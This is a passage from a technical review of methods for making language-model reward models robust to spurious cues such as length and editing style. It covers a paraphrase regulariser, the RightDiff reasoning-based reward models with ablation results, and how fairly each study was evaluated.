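With the regulariser, the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the changed pairs on Chat Hard shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the changed pairs rose by only 3.6 points. In safety, accuracy fell on both, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Safety accuracy may have fallen because HelpSteer2 contains no dedicated safety examples.

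The evidence that the training generalised is stronger. Paraphrasing was the only change the reward model had trained on. On Chat Hard, the drop after paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop for the other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. In reasoning, too, the drop shrank for the other changes but not for paraphrases. A reward model that had only learned to recognise Llama's paraphrases would have shown the opposite pattern.

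Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to select the best of 64 responses, and trained a policy on responses selected this way. In these experiments, responses obtained with the regularised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. Stricter control for length did not change the overall result. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the training paraphrases and judged the responses, so a different judge would make the comparison more convincing.

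### RightDiff

Another approach leaves the responses as they are and trains the reward model to identify which of their differences should matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, did this with generative reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each pair, the reward model works in four stages:

1. It lists the differences between the responses and marks each one as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length that the user didn't ask for.
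2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and picks a winner.

A much larger language model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples. It had to write the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without access to the full responses. This makes it harder to choose an answer first and invent criteria to justify it. Chen and colleagues kept the examples whose verdict matched the original preference label and used 50,000 of them for the initial training.

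They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the reward model judged correctly only some of the time. Let $K$ be the number of reasons in the reference explanation and $s_{ij}$ the score, from 0 to 1, for how well the reward model's claim $i$ matches reference reason $j$. The training reward is

$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matched } (i,j)} s_{ij}$$

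If there are four reference reasons and the reward model matches three of them with scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, it earns 0.625 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Each claim can match only one reason, so a vague claim can't earn credit for several. Listing dozens of differences doesn't help, because only the first $K$ claims count.

The ablations with Qwen3-8B show what each part adds and how it affects spurious correctness (right verdicts with unsound reasons):

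| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Reasons and verdict added instead of multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

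Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style can favour the wrong response. This suggests that the reward model was learning shortcuts that work on ordinary pairs. The fall in spurious correctness is weaker evidence, because the full method directly rewards agreement with reference reasons. The full method's gain on RM-Bench is more independent evidence, but the paper reports only domain averages, not separate accuracies for Easy, Normal and Hard. We can't tell how much of the gain came from less style bias and how much from better recognition of errors.

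Chen and colleagues say their reward model outperforms all open-source ones, but they don't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did very well on RM-Bench but also agreed with many suspect labels.

Chen and colleagues also used the reward models' preferences to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the 8B RightDiff model won 47.1% of comparisons, or 42.5% after adjustment for length. Both were the highest in the study, and they present them as evidence of resistance to length bias. But before DPO, adjusting for length raised the policy's win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%. After DPO, the adjustment lowered it by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. DPO with the RightDiff model therefore raised the adjusted win rate by 6.3 points, less than half the 13.6-point gain in the unadjusted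 rate.

### Learning the marks of the editing

Training on edited responses can teach a reward model to recognise the editing. The risk depends largely on which side of each pair is edited. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, the GPT-4o rewrite always loses, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising any phrase typical of GPT-4o's rewrites. Their test gives some protection, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair and its general habits should mostly cancel out. But the instructions for adding the attribute were the same in training and testing, so any stock phrase they tend to produce would appear in the losing response in both.

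In CROME's training pairs, Gemini's improved answers beat the originals and its worsened answers lose to them, so Gemini's general style doesn't consistently predict the winner, unless the filtering upset that balance. A reward model could still learn to recognise signs of deliberate damage. Wu and colleagues' regulariser carries the least risk of teaching such cues, because it penalises any change in score caused by paraphrasing.

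A fair test of whether the training worked needs types of edit that the reward model hasn't trained on, a different editor from the one that wrote the training pairs, and natural pairs that nobody edited:

| Study | New types of edit | Different editor | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Yes, reWordBench | Yes, mostly programs and GPT-4o | Yes: a gain on RewardBench, a slight loss on UltraFeedback |
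| Bharadwaj and colleagues | None reported | No, GPT-4o for both | Yes: RewardBench almost unchanged |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, all changes except paraphrasing | Yes, except for paraphrasing | Yes: a loss of 1.7 to 5.7 points on RewardBench |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, RM-Bench; no edits in training | Yes, GPT-4o | Yes: a gain on RewardBench |

The evidence that training on edited pairs carries over to other edits is therefore strongest for CROME and the regulariser, but the regulariser also lowered accuracy on natural pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues could strengthen their result with little extra work by having a different language model write the test pairs.

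Malik and colleagues found that reward models reject deliberate mistakes more reliably than natural ones, which makes natural pairs particularly important for testing. In their most direct test of this kind, Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose among $N$ of Gemma's own unedited solutions to GSM8K problems, whose correctness didn't depend on an LLM's judgment. CROME chose correct solutions more often than either baseline across the values of $N$ they tried.
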